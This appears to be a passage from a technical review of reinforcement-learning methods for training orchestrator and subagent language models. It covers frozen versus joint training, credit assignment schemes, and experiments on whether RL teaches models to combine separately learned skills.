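Less is publicly known about K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that Moonshot released in July 2026. The abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026) mentions reinforcement learning on general, agentic and coding tasks, but not swarm training. The launch post (Kimi, 2026) describes more than 20 subagents analyzing gravitational waves in parallel, but doesn't explain how the model learned to direct them. A help page, Kimi's *Agent Swarm*, still names PARL as the training method and lists a "K3 Swarm" option in the app. This suggests that PARL is still in use, but doesn't establish that Moonshot used it to train K3 itself.

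K3 also scored 90.4% on BrowseComp with a million-token context and no context management. A longer context may reduce the need for a swarm on search tasks, though K3 is also a stronger model in other ways.

### Other ways to train the orchestrator

Three other methods also freeze the subagents but differ in what the orchestrator learns from. AOrchestra uses imitation or changes to the prompt. *E3-ORCH* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) introduces E³-Orch, which uses reinforcement learning with a separate reward for cost. POrchestra, from *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026), learns from the final result and from problems that subagents report with their instructions.

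| Method | What the orchestrator learns from | Cost term | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARL | Final result, with temporary rewards for parallel and finished subtasks | Limit on critical steps | WideSearch: 72.8% alone, 79.0% as a swarm |
| AOrchestra, imitation | 2,000 recorded attempts by a stronger model | None in training | GAIA: 57.0% before, 68.5% after |
| AOrchestra, prompt changes | Success and cost of earlier attempts | Dollars per task | GAIA: 72.1% before, 75.2% after |
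| E³-Orch | Success, cost and valid plans | Tokens, compared with alternative plans | 0.7 to 3.8 points above the best baseline on each benchmark |
| POrchestra | Final result and subagents' feedback | None | GAIA: 67.5% before, 77.9% after |

#### AOrchestra

Ruan and colleagues write the orchestrator's goal as the probability of success minus λ times the cost, but they didn't use it as a reward for reinforcement learning. They first trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, to imitate attempts in which Gemini 3 Flash was the orchestrator. Imitation doesn't penalize cost, and the average cost per task rose from $0.36 to $0.68 as the trained orchestrator attempted 56% more delegations.

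They then tried changing only the prompt of a Gemini orchestrator. In each of five rounds, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read six attempts with their results and costs, then edited the orchestrator's instructions. The average cost fell from $0.70 to $0.57, while success rose by 3 points, or five of GAIA's 165 tasks. The orchestrator had become better at choosing which model to use for each subtask.

The benefit of the framework itself, before any training, is less certain. In Ruan and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3 Flash solved 49.1% of GAIA tasks as an ordinary single agent and 80.0% within AOrchestra, at about 11 times the cost. When Feng and colleagues ran the same comparison, the scores were 69.1% and 76.4%, a gain of 7 points rather than 31. With DeepSeek-V3.2 doing the work, AOrchestra did slightly worse than the single agent. The size of the gain evidently depends a great deal on the tools and prompts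 given to the single agent.

#### E³-Orch

In E³-Orch, the orchestrator first proposes a milestone, such as "all rows copied". It then writes a plan that lists the subtasks, their dependencies and the subagent assigned to each. Subtasks that don't depend on each other run in parallel. Once it has the results, the orchestrator proposes the next milestone or gives its final answer.

Training starts with several complete attempts at a task. Liu and colleagues then go back to randomly chosen milestones and plans, have the orchestrator make a different choice, and run the rest of the task again. Two plans that start from the same history can then be compared by what follows. Each choice gets three rewards:

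- The performance reward depends on how many of the attempts that follow from the choice succeed, and on how many there were. It is the estimated probability that the choice has a higher success rate than one that failed in the same number of attempts.
- The cost reward compares the tokens used after the choice with the average for alternatives from the same point, divided by their standard deviation.
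- The completeness reward is 1 if the milestone or plan has a valid format and can be carried out, and 0 otherwise.

The performance reward formula gives 0.83 for one success in one attempt, 0.92 for two in four and 0.996 for four in four. It gives 0.5 for no successes, however many attempts are made. A single lucky success therefore adds less to the reward than repeated successes do. The reward also rises much more between no successes and a few than between a few and many.

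The cost reward is simpler. If three alternative plans use 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens, they get about +1.2, 0 and −1.2. The method normalises each of the three kinds of reward separately before adding them, so that one with a large spread doesn't dominate the total.

With a 7-billion-parameter orchestrator, E³-Orch had the best score on all seven benchmarks, which covered mathematics, household tasks, shopping and research. Its performance per token was 1.16 to 1.59 times that of the best baseline. Removing the reward for using fewer tokens increased token use by 24% to 82% but lowered scores by only about 1 or 2 points. Replacing the branching attempts with independent ones lowered scores more, by 3.5 to 4.2 points.

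The orchestrator also learned to match models to tasks. During training, the share of work it gave to the weaker, cheaper model rose from 59% to 75% on mathematics problems but fell from 55% to 32% on ALFWorld's household tasks.

#### POrchestra

In the methods above, a subagent with bad instructions usually keeps going until it finishes or runs out of steps. A POrchestra subagent can pause, report what is blocking it and ask for a different goal, more context, other tools or a larger budget. The orchestrator can change the subagent's instructions without losing the work so far, or stop the subagent.

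These requests also provide training data. Suppose a subagent asks which time format to use because the orchestrator forgot to include it. Training then takes three steps:

1. The model decides whether the original instructions caused the problem. If the user had changed the requirements halfway through, for example, it would discard the request.
2. If the instructions were at fault, the model writes a short piece of advice, such as "state the time format".
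3. The orchestrator learns to choose, without the advice, what the same model would choose with it.

The loss for one attempt is

L = −R Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ) + λ Σ D(π ‖ π⁺)

Here R is the final reward, π is the orchestrator and π⁺ is the same model with the advice in its context. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart their choices are. The first sum covers every orchestrator decision, including when to finish, so POrchestra trains the stopping decision that Zhang found neglected. If R is 0, the first term is zero, but the orchestrator can still learn from the advice.

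Feng and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter orchestrator, first by imitation and then with this loss. Its GAIA score rose from 67.5% to 72.4% after imitation and to 77.9% at the end. On GAIA2, where conditions can change during a task, its score rose from 29.7% to 43.8% and then to 49.2%. Without the advice, the final scores were 76.1% and 46.1%, so the advice added about 2 points on GAIA, a difference of only three tasks, and about 3 on GAIA2. It added almost 8 points on the GAIA2 tasks that involve changing requirements or timing.

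POrchestra can be cheap to run even though the loss has no cost term. On GAIA2, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the subagent and an orchestrator that had no special training, it solved 55.5% of tasks at 36% lower cost than a single agent, which solved 44.5%. Each subagent had a shorter context and fewer tool descriptions to read, and could ask for help before wasting many steps.

### More parallel subagents need not save more time

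*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, August 2026) is a benchmark that compares ten models as orchestrators on 400 tasks. Every orchestrator chooses its subagents from the same pool of models and can't use the task's tools itself. The benchmark measures the average number of subagents running at once and how many times faster the job finishes than it would if the same work ran one piece at a time.

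Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents at once, as one might expect after PARL training. But Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time while running only a moderate number, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved at least as much time as K2.5 with slightly fewer subagents. Gao and colleagues attribute the difference to how well the orchestrator avoids waiting and repeated work.

The orchestrator's own time can have the same effect. Suppose it spends 10 minutes planning and merging results, and five subagents work for 5 minutes each in parallel. The job takes 15 minutes, compared with 35 if the subagents ran one after another, so it is 2.3 times faster. If the orchestrator needs 2 minutes and uses three such subagents, the job takes 7 minutes instead of 17, which is 2.4 times faster.

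K2.5 also scored only 12.1 on SwarmBench's version of WideSearch, compared with 38.7 for GPT-5.4 and 30.4 for DeepSeek-V3.2. The benefit of its orchestration training may depend on using Moonshot's own tools and subagents, or on K2.5 being able to search for itself. A builder planning to use a trained orchestrator with different subagents should therefore test that combination first.

Running subagents in parallel doesn't always improve accuracy. With GPT-5.4 as the orchestrator, the parallel swarm scored 38.7 on wide search, while AOrchestra, which runs its subagents one after another, scored 38.6. On questions about large collections of documents, the swarm scored 48.8 and AOrchestra scored 36.0. A language model that judged the orchestrators' work rated them lower on combining results than on dividing or delegating tasks.

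Better information can reduce some of these weaknesses. Gao and colleagues gave the GPT-5.4 orchestrator written lessons from earlier attempts, including notes on what each subagent model did well. Its score on finding the causes of software failures rose from 10.0 to 16.4, and removing the notes about the models hurt performance more than removing any other kind of lesson. But the lessons came from attempts at the same benchmark, so the gain on new tasks could be smaller.

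### The limits of a frozen subagent

An orchestrator can learn to avoid a subagent's weaknesses, but it can't remove them. If no subagent can fix the most difficult caller, better delegation won't make the test suite pass.

With frozen subagents of 7 billion parameters, E³-Orch succeeded on 70.2% of ALFWorld tasks. A single model from the same Qwen2.5 family reached 77.6% when trained directly, even with plain GRPO. The comparison isn't strict, because E³-Orch trained one orchestrator on several kinds of tasks, while the GRPO model specialised in ALFWorld. Still, it suggests that training the subagents may help more when they are weak, and some experiments that train both the orchestrator and the subagents support this.

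When Liu and colleagues replaced the small subagents with GPT-5-mini, without retraining the orchestrator, success on ALFWorld rose to 95.1%, compared with 87.1% for GPT-5-mini working alone. A practical advantage of keeping subagents separate is that they can be upgraded this easily.

Before choosing a method, the builder of the database agent can test whether the orchestrator or the subagent needs training. An engineer writes careful instructions for 50 caller updates, and the frozen subagent attempts each update several times. If it usually succeeds with these instructions but fails with the orchestrator's, the orchestrator needs training. If it also fails with the engineer's, the subagent needs training or replacing.

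## Training orchestrator and subagents together

If a frozen subagent can't handle the most difficult caller, the builder can train the subagent along with the orchestrator. Joint training updates both from the same attempts at the whole task, so the orchestrator learns what the subagent can do and the subagent learns to work from the orchestrator's instructions.

Each side then has a partner that keeps changing, whereas *E³-Orch* keeps its subagents frozen. Suppose the orchestrator always states the time format, and the subagent always looks it up anyway. The orchestrator could save words by leaving the format out, and the subagent could save a turn by not looking it up. Either change is harmless by itself, but if both happen in the same update, the subagent no longer knows the format.

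The number of subagent runs also varies, so one attempt at the database move may use two subagents and another ten. When the test suite fails, training has to account for how much the orchestrator and each subagent contributed to the failure. The Kimi team froze its subagents largely to avoid these problems.

### M-GRPO: a separate comparison for each role

Hong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Deep Research*, train two separate models, an orchestrator and a subagent that searches the web and reads pages. Their method, M-GRPO, works as follows for each question:

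1. The system makes eight attempts. In each one, the orchestrator may call the subagent any number of times.
2. The orchestrator's reward is 0.1 for a valid format plus 0.9 for a correct answer. GRPO compares the eight rewards.
3. The method adjusts each attempt to exactly eight subagent runs. It duplicates random runs if there are too few and drops random runs if there are too many.
4. Every subagent run gets its own reward, and GRPO compares all 64 runs with each other.
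5. Each model learns from its own advantages.

If an attempt used only two subagent runs, each run is counted about four times. Every attempt therefore has the same total weight in the subagent's update, no matter how often the orchestrator delegated. Hong and colleagues choose the fixed count so that about 99% of attempts stay within it, so runs are rarely dropped.

The subagent's reward is

R = 0.1 × format + 0.4 × whole-task correctness + 0.5 × judged quality

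where a language model judges how well the subagent carried out its subtask. An invalid format makes the whole reward zero. The table uses invented quality scores.

| Subagent run | Format | Whole task | Judged quality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good work, task succeeds | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Good work, task fails | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.55 |
| Poor work, task succeeds | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| Poor work, task fails | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.20 |

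A subagent that did well in a failed task gets 0.1 + 0 + 0.45 = 0.55. If these four runs were the whole group, the mean would be 0.575, and the good run in the failed task would have an advantage of −0.09. With only the outcome reward, its advantage would be −1. The judge's score removes most of this undeserved penalty, although poor work in a successful task still gets a slightly higher reward than good work in a failed one.

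Hong and colleagues call the balance between the 0.4 and 0.5 weights crucial. More weight on the outcome would punish subagents for other agents' mistakes, and more weight on the judge would reward work that doesn't help the final answer. Their ablations don't test other weights. M-GRPO also compares runs on different subtasks, so a subagent may get a positive advantage just because its subtask was easier.

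Every agent in the experiments was a version of Qwen3 with 30 billion parameters. Training both the orchestrator and the subagent gave better results than training only the orchestrator or using a single agent on GAIA, XBench-DeepSearch (open-ended web research) and WebWalkerQA (finding information across the pages of a website). Rewards during training were highest when both agents were trained, lower when the subagent was frozen and lowest with the single agent. Hong and colleagues plot the benchmark scores without listing them, so the size of the gain is hard to judge.

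Co-training used 64 GPUs, 32 for each model, while the single agent used 32 and had only one set of weights to train. The single agent's lower score may therefore be partly due to its smaller training budget. The frozen-subagent version is a better comparison for co-training because it has the same two models and started from the same checkpoint.

### When one agent appears mostly in difficult attempts

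GRPO would normally use one mean and one standard deviation for all the agents in a group of attempts. Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. MAS*, show that this can make training unstable when some agents act mainly in attempts that go unusually well or badly. The average squared size of agent k's update grows roughly in proportion to

(σₖ² + (μₖ − μ)²) / σ²

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the reward over the whole group, and μₖ and σₖ are the same quantities over only the steps where agent k acted.

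Suppose seven of eight attempts at the database move pass. The orchestrator calls a repair subagent once in each of two attempts, and one of those two passes. Then μ is 0.875 and σ² is 0.109, while μₖ is 0.5 and σₖ² is 0.25, so the factor is 3.6. The successful repair gets an advantage of +0.38, and the failed one gets −2.65. *Dr. MAS* instead uses the subagent's own mean and standard deviation, so the advantages become +1 and −1 and the factor becomes 1.

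With this change, average accuracy was 5.6% higher than with ordinary GRPO on mathematics and 15.2% higher on search, and most of the spikes in update size disappeared. The method worked both when agents shared weights and when they had separate weights. However, if the repair subagent acts in only one attempt in a group, its reward equals the mean, so it learns nothing from that group.

### One model in both roles

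Giving both roles to one model saves memory, but every update to one role also changes the other. *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (2025) takes this approach. The model works in a main thread and can open a branch for a subtask. When the branch returns, its detailed steps drop out of the main context. The training method, FoldGRPO, trains the model on the main thread and the branches together. It also adds token-level rewards to guide when the model opens and closes branches. For each token, the model trains with the same shortened context it had when it wrote that token.

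*FoldAct* (Shao, Miao and colleagues, 2025) points out that even a single model can change its own inputs as it trains, because it later reads the summaries it writes. The method therefore computes separate losses for summaries and for other actions, and adds another that keeps the model's behaviour with shortened context close to its behaviour with the full history. It also trains on selected segments to reduce computation. The whole method made training 5.19 times as fast.

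Shared weights also weaken one argument for freezing the subagents. If a builder trains the orchestrator with subagents that run an old copy of the model, then uses the new copy in both roles, the orchestrator has never worked with the new subagents. *From Delegation to Coordination* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection to the method behind Kimi K2.5. Keeping the old copy for the subagents after training would avoid the mismatch.

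### Comparing several attempts at several plans

An attempt can fail because the plan was bad or because a good plan was executed badly. HiMAC makes one attempt with each plan, so a good plan can lose because of a single mistake. *JHiMA-WebRL* (Mondal and Wang, 2026) uses nested groups to separate the two causes. A decomposer writes three plans for a task on a website, and an actor makes seven attempts with each. The method computes the decomposer's advantage by comparing the plans' success rates, and the actor's by comparing only attempts with the same plan.

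Suppose plan A succeeds in five of its seven attempts, and plans B and C in two each. The average success rate is 43%. Mondal and Wang don't divide by the standard deviation, so the advantages are as follows:

| Plan | Success rate | Decomposer | Actor, if it succeeds | Actor, if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71% | +0.29 | +0.29 | −0.71 |
| B | 29% | −0.14 | +0.71 | −0.29 |
| C | 29% | −0.14 | +0.71 | −0.29 |

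The actor gets more credit for succeeding with a poor plan and more blame for failing with a good one. Differences between plans account for a sixth of the variance in these 21 rewards, and comparing attempts within each plan removes that variance from the actor's training. *MoRSE* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses the same effect in a system that freezes one base model and trains small sets of added weights for different roles and subtasks. The system computes one advantage by comparing answers that used the same added weights, and uses another to train the component that chooses the weights.

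Mondal and Wang tested their method on 154 web tasks, using one 7-billion-parameter model for each role. Both models first learned by imitation.

| Reinforcement learning after imitation | Success |
|---|---|
| Decomposer and actor | 37.2% |
| Actor only, with a frozen decomposer | 33.4% |
| Neither | 35.1% |
| Actor only, with no decomposer and 21 attempts per task | 34.9% |

The gap between joint training and a frozen decomposer is about six tasks. Each score is an average over four evaluations, but Mondal and Wang warn that gaps this small could be due to variation between runs. Joint training also barely changed how well progress through the subtasks predicted success. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the prediction scored 0.836 before reinforcement learning and 0.838 after. The subtasks were already informative, so any improvement probably came from elsewhere, such as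 a better fit between the plans and the actor.

### Measuring what each subagent contributed

Another way to divide credit is to compare the result with what would have happened without a particular subagent. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, does this for every combination of agents. It averages how much an agent adds over all the orders in which the agents could join. For two subagents, A and B, A's value is

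φ_A = ½[v(A) − v(neither)] + ½[v(A and B) − v(B)]

where v is the chance that the test suite passes when the orchestrator has the work of only those subagents and does the rest itself. Suppose A writes the migration script and B updates the callers. The chance is 0 with neither, 0.3 with only A, 0.1 with only B and 0.8 with both.

- A's credit is ½(0.3 − 0) + ½(0.8 − 0.1) = 0.5.
- B's credit is ½(0.1 − 0) + ½(0.8 − 0.3) = 0.3.

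The credits add up to 0.8, the full gain from using both. With eight subagents, the exact calculation would need the results of 256 combinations.

#### SHARP

SHARP, the method in *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), needs only one extra result for each subagent. It hides that subagent's report, has the rest of the system answer without it, and takes the difference:

credit = result with everyone − result without this subagent

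In the database example, this would give A 0.7 and B 0.5, which add up to more than the total gain. SHARP can also give too little credit. If two subagents find the same missing fact and either report would be enough, the exact Shapley value is 0.5 for each, but SHARP gives both 0.

In SHARP, each subagent's reward is 0.9 times the whole-task result, plus 0.9 times this credit, plus 0.1 times a score for valid tool calls. The orchestrator's credit is proportional to the average positive credit of its subagents. Since the result is either 0 or 1, no subagent can get positive credit in a failed attempt. Even one that did excellent work gets 0, and one whose report caused the failure gets −1. M-GRPO instead uses a judge that can reward good work in a failed task.

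SHARP's credit is also only as reliable as the check on the final answer. In one published example, the question was which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. A subagent correctly reported that formal parties didn't exist yet, and the system answered accordingly. Without the report, the system answered "Democratic-Republican", which matched the answer key, so SHARP counted the subagent as harmful.

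With an 8-billion-parameter model in both roles, SHARP averaged 32.56% on four research benchmarks, compared with 30.81% for MATPO, a joint method that gives every agent the same outcome reward. On MuSiQue, whose questions require several facts, accuracy rose from 47.0% to 50.8%, a gain of about eight of the 200 test questions. Accuracy rose only to 47.6% when just the orchestrator received SHARP's credit, and to 48.0% when just the subagents did. The share of harmful subagent calls fell from 5.48% to 4.40%.

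The extra runs raised the time per training batch from 684 to 1,345 seconds, though the trained system used about 9% fewer tokens per question. For coding tasks, the builder would have to restore the files as well as hide the report, because the subagent's edits would otherwise still be on the disk.

#### COLLATOR

The same comparison can assign credit to parts of the orchestrator's plan. In *COLLATOR* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the orchestrator writes a specification that gives each subagent a duty, a model size and the earlier results it should receive. Training then changes one field, runs the edited version and compares its reward with the original's. For example, it might switch the subagent that updates callers from a large model to a smaller one. If the tests still pass and the run uses fewer tokens, the orchestrator learns to prefer the smaller model. This part of the update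 applies only to the words that name the model, so it doesn't reward or punish the rest of the plan.

COLLATOR keeps its subagents frozen, so it isn't joint training, but a joint system could use it to assign the orchestrator's share of the credit. On three sets of short questions, COLLATOR's extra training raised accuracy by 0.8 to 1.2 points and cut token use by 10% to 32%. Each comparison would take more compute on long tasks, although the method can reuse results from subagents that an edit doesn't affect.

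#### A judge that can only cancel credit

Wu, Liu and colleagues' method, LEAD-RL, avoids running anything twice. A judge sees the correct answer, the subagent's instructions, its report and the evidence it found, but not whether the whole system succeeded. It labels the report helpful, neutral or harmful, and treats any verdict below 80% confidence as neutral. With an advantage of +1 for a successful attempt and −1 for a failed one, a subagent gets:

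| Report | Attempt succeeds | Attempt fails |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | +1 | 0 |
| Neutral | +1 | −1 |
| Harmful | 0 | −1 |

LEAD-RL then divides the credit by the number of subagents that still have any, so that attempts with many subagents don't dominate the update. The judge can cancel credit but not create it, so a subagent that fools the judge in a failed attempt only avoids a penalty. M-GRPO's subagent has more to gain from fooling its judge, because half of its reward comes from the judge.

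On BrowseComp, LEAD-RL was 2.49 points more accurate than joint training that gave all agents the same credit. It also needed 24.5% fewer critical steps, even though the reward did not favour speed. Wu and colleagues suggest that more reliable reports reduced the need for repeat searches.

### Whether joint training helps by itself

Joint training methods usually update both models and add a way to coordinate them. *JoMoHa* (Wu, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tests these two changes separately on ALFWorld, the household simulation. One model, the Engineer, writes a harness, a program that tracks the task and guides a second model, the Solver, in carrying it out. Although the pair isn't an orchestrator and a subagent, the Engineer similarly sets the conditions for the Solver's work, and both learn from the same pass-or-fail result.

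| Training | Success |
|---|---|
| Engineer only | 80.5% |
| Both, without coordination | 88.5% |
| Solver only, with no learned harness | 89.5% |
| Solver only, with a frozen Engineer | 90.5% |
| Both, with coordination | 97.0% |

Simply training both models did no better than freezing the Engineer. The coordinated version makes four changes:

- Each model has its own critic, which receives a short description of the conditions the two models are working under.
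- Each critic scales its targets separately, because the Engineer writes one program while the Solver takes many turns.
- An attempt counts for more or less depending on how likely the current version of the partner would be to act the same way.
- In every third round, only the Solver learns.

Each of these changes alone raised success to between 91.5% and 92.5%, at most one percentage point above the frozen Engineer's best checkpoint (91.5%). All four together raised it to 97.0%. The last change is also a form of freezing, though a temporary one.

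#### When the models grow apart

Training the models in long alternating phases worked much worse. The success rate rose from 83.0% to 90.5% after the first stage, then fell to 78.5%, 48.5% and 31.5%. To find out why, the researchers tested Solvers from two successive stages with the same saved harness.

| Solver | Without the harness | With the harness | Effect of the harness |
|---|---|---|---|
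| Earlier | 82.5% | 78.5% | −4.0 points |
| Later | 48.0% | 31.0% | −17.0 points |

The later Solver had become less capable, and the same harness now hurt its performance more. In one task, it could clean a sponge and put it on a cart in 14 turns without the harness. With the harness, it ran out of time after 50 turns because the program did not register that the sponge was already clean and kept sending the Solver back. HiMAC also alternated between planning and acting, with good results, but it switched within every round of training.

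#### A case where training one agent worked better

*When Does Specialist RL Help a Small-Model Multi-Agent Pipeline?* (Karabiyik, 2026), a student project at Stanford, found that joint training was worse than no reinforcement learning. The pipeline had five agents with 3 billion parameters each. On 50 questions about financial documents, it scored 46% after imitation learning alone, 38% to 42% after joint training, and 56% after training only the agent that extracts facts. The gain from 46% to 56% is five questions, so this is weak evidence about joint training in general.

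The same project shows that improving a subagent can make the whole system worse. On 100 clinical questions, training raised the extractor's reward from about 0.39 to 0.53, but the pipeline's score fell from 66% to 57%. The agent that wrote the final answers had been trained on the old extractor's output and was still frozen. After Karabiyik retrained it on the new output, the score rose to 67%.

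### Choosing between frozen and joint training

The previous section's test with an engineer's instructions shows whether the orchestrator or the subagent is weak. If only the orchestrator is weak, training the subagent too brings little benefit and forces the orchestrator to adapt to a subagent that keeps changing. If the subagent is weak, joint training makes the most sense when the subagent's best behaviour depends on how the orchestrator divides the work.

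Builders may have to leave a subagent frozen because they normally can't change the weights of another company's model. Frozen subagents are also easier to share among several orchestrators. A subagent trained jointly with an orchestrator may come to depend on how that orchestrator behaves, though the dependence need not be severe. JoMoHa's final harness reached 96.5% success with its own Solver and 95.0% with one from much earlier in training.

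Joint training also needs a good way to divide credit among the agents. In the database migration, a program can test each caller, so a subagent can get a reliable reward even when another subagent breaks the migration. When the final answer is the only evidence, the builder needs a judge or extra runs to divide credit, and mistakes in either can train the subagents badly. If neither is reliable, freezing the subagents is safer.

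A builder who needs to train both can start with the orchestrator, then train the subagent on the instructions that this orchestrator writes. Short phases are safer than long ones. After each phase, the builder should test every pairing of old and new orchestrator and subagent on the same held-out tasks. Suppose the new orchestrator succeeds in 70% of database moves with the old subagent and 55% with the new one, while the old orchestrator does equally well with both. The new subagent is no worse in general, but it works less well with the new orchestrator, so the builder should restore the old subagent or adapt the new pair to each other before training further.

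## Whether separately trained skills combine

An agent may do each stage of the database move reliably in training and still fail at the whole job. To find out when this happens, researchers use small artificial tasks that let them control exactly which skills a model practises and which combinations of them it sees.

### Single operations against sequences

In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to work with data structures such as lists, trees and hash tables. One copy practised single operations, such as inserting 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3] to get [1, 2, 4, 3]. The other practised sequences of operations, such as making that insertion, then deleting the item at position 0 and inserting 5 at position 1 to get [2, 5, 4, 3].

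Both copies trained for 30 GRPO updates, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Training problems had lengths of 5 to 10, and test problems had lengths of up to 30. He et al. compared three kinds of sequence.

| Kind of sequence | Accuracy on sequences after training on single operations | Accuracy on sequences after training on sequences |
|---|---|---|
| One skill repeated, such as insertions only | Slightly better than before training | Clearly better |
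| Two skills mixed, insertions and deletions | Little or no better | Clearly better |
| Branches that merge | Little better, and soon near zero as problems get longer | Much better, but falls sharply as problems get longer |

In the branching task, the model repeatedly splits a list of numbers in half, summarises each piece, and merges the summaries. It has to remember results from one branch while it works on another.

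Transfer in the other direction worked well. The copy that practised sequences was about as good at single operations as the copy that practised only single operations. The same pattern appeared with mixed insertions and deletions in two models from other families, OLMo and Llama. He and colleagues plot the accuracies but don't give the numbers, so the size of the gaps is harder to judge than the pattern.

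Each sequence contained 5 to 10 operations, so the copy that trained on sequences carried out several times as many operations in the same number of updates. This doesn't explain the branching result, though, because both copies could already do the single operations almost perfectly.

### Compounding errors and unfamiliar states

Small errors add up over a long task. If an agent updates each caller correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all 40 callers right only 67% of the time.

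The agent may also meet states in the whole task that were rare in practice. He and colleagues combine both problems in one bound:

P(whole task fails) ≤ C · ε

Here ε is the agent's error rate on the single steps it practised. For each situation, take the ratio r to be the average number of times it comes up in a whole task divided by its share of the practice steps. The coverage factor C is the largest r. C is at least the number of steps in the task, and equals that number only when each situation makes up the same share of the practice steps as of the whole task.

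Suppose a task has ten steps and the agent gets 1% of its practice steps wrong. If practice matches the whole tasks perfectly, C is 10, so the agent fails at most 10% of whole tasks. Now suppose the last step always starts from a situation that makes up only 1% of practice. C becomes 1 / 0.01 = 100, and the bound rises to 100%. An agent that fails only in that situation would reach this bound, since it would get 1% of its practice steps wrong and fail every whole task. For the database agent, the rare situation might be updating callers after a migration that kept local times.

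The bound can fail completely for branching tasks. When several steps are ready at once, the agent must choose one, and practice on single steps never includes this choice, so even a perfect score on single steps doesn't guarantee any level of success on the whole task.

The bound is also optimistic in assuming that the agent is equally likely to get a step wrong whether the step stands alone or comes in the middle of a long task. Language models often do worse with a long context.

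Training on whole tasks can also improve single steps, for a simpler reason. If a mistake on the first step always ruins the task, an agent that rarely fails the whole task must rarely fail the first step. But many agents can repair their mistakes. In Zhu and colleagues' program repair experiments, described earlier, training on whole tasks raised the final score while the quality of single steps fell. Whole-task training therefore improves single steps less reliably when the agent can test its work and try again.

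He and colleagues also ran a small pilot with software tools. They trained one model on 300 requests that each needed one function call, and another on 300 that each needed several. The model trained on single calls did poorly on requests for several calls, while the other model did well on both kinds. The model trained on single calls may have learned to stop after one. The pilot also hardly tests whether a model can build on its own earlier results, because the calls in these requests run in parallel, as when a user asks for the weather in several cities.

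### Whether reinforcement learning can teach combination

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it has only learned separately. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Yuan, Chen and colleagues taught a model functions that change a string of letters, and found that reinforcement learning could then teach it to apply one function to the result of another.

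In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) report a result that they note is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. They used arithmetic problems in which unfamiliar symbols stand for the numbers 0 to 10. They first trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to imitate worked solutions to separate problems, then trained it with GRPO on chains of three to five problems, where each answer feeds into the next. GRPO improved the model substantially if the worked solutions had also included some two-part chains, but otherwise brought no improvement, even though the model could do the separate problems.

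In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen models with reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills and tested them on problems that needed two skills together. For example, a model might practise finding the greatest common divisor of whole numbers and finding the roots of polynomials, then be tested on finding the greatest common divisor of two polynomials. The models became noticeably better at harder versions of the problems they had practised but improved only a little on the combined ones.

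*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (Cheng, Yin and colleagues, 2025) combined two skills in a 1.5-billion-parameter model: recalling facts learned in training and using facts given in the prompt. The facts were about invented people. A combined question might ask for the occupation of the business partner of a magazine's chief editor. The prompt names the editor, and the model has to remember who the partner is and what the partner's occupation is.

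| What the model imitated | New combinations of familiar relations | Questions with a relation new to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Remembering and reading, separately | 28.2% | 24.1% |
| Combined questions | 76.3% | 18.4% |

Neither model was good at questions with a new relation. Cheng and colleagues then trained with GRPO on 12,800 combined questions. This nearly doubled the accuracy of the model that had learned both skills separately, but helped far less when a model had learned only one.

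Reinforcement learning also seemed to do more than make existing abilities reliable. Cheng and colleagues gave the models up to 512 attempts at each question. Even with 512 attempts, the model that had learned the two skills separately solved fewer questions before GRPO than after it. For the model that had imitated combined answers, this gap disappeared by 32 attempts.

### What explains the disagreement

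In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison using Yuan and colleagues' string functions. They took a model already trained to imitate solutions with three functions in a row, then trained one copy on single functions and another on three-function problems, each for 300 updates. On new problems with four functions, the starting model scored 4.8%. Training on single functions raised this to 14.8%, and training on three-function problems raised it to 42.6%.

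The experiments are easier to reconcile when one separates what a model had learned before reinforcement learning from what it practised during it.

| Experiment | Learned beforehand | Practised in reinforcement learning | Result on combined problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | General abilities | Single operations | Little or no gain |
| Sun and colleagues | General abilities | Separate skills | Small gain |
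| Kong and colleagues | Three-function examples | Single functions | 4.8% to 14.8% |
| Kong and colleagues | Three-function examples | Three-function problems | 4.8% to 42.6% |
| Yuan and colleagues | Single functions | Combined functions | Learned to combine |
| Cheng and colleagues | Both skills separately | Combined questions | Accuracy nearly doubled |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | Separate problems | Chains of three to five | No gain |
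| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | Separate problems and two-part chains | Chains of three to five | Large gain |

Every large gain came from practising combinations of skills during reinforcement learning, so Yuan and colleagues' hopeful result is not evidence that training on the parts alone is enough. The dispute is over whether a model also needs to see combinations before reinforcement learning starts.

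The answer probably depends on whether the model sometimes succeeds at the start. Kong and colleagues work out how much reinforcement learning can favour a useful behaviour, such as checking the time format before writing a migration script. Let p be the share of attempts that include the behaviour, Δ the difference it makes to the chance of success, and S the overall success rate. Among successful attempts, the behaviour is more common by

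p(1 − p)Δ / S

Suppose the agent checks the format in 10% of attempts. It succeeds in 60% of those and in 10% of the others, so S is 15% and Δ is 0.5. The formula gives 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5 / 0.15 = 0.3, so 40% of the successful attempts include the check, compared with 10% of all attempts. Training on the successes therefore makes the check more common. If the agent never checks the format, p is zero and this training can't reinforce the check.

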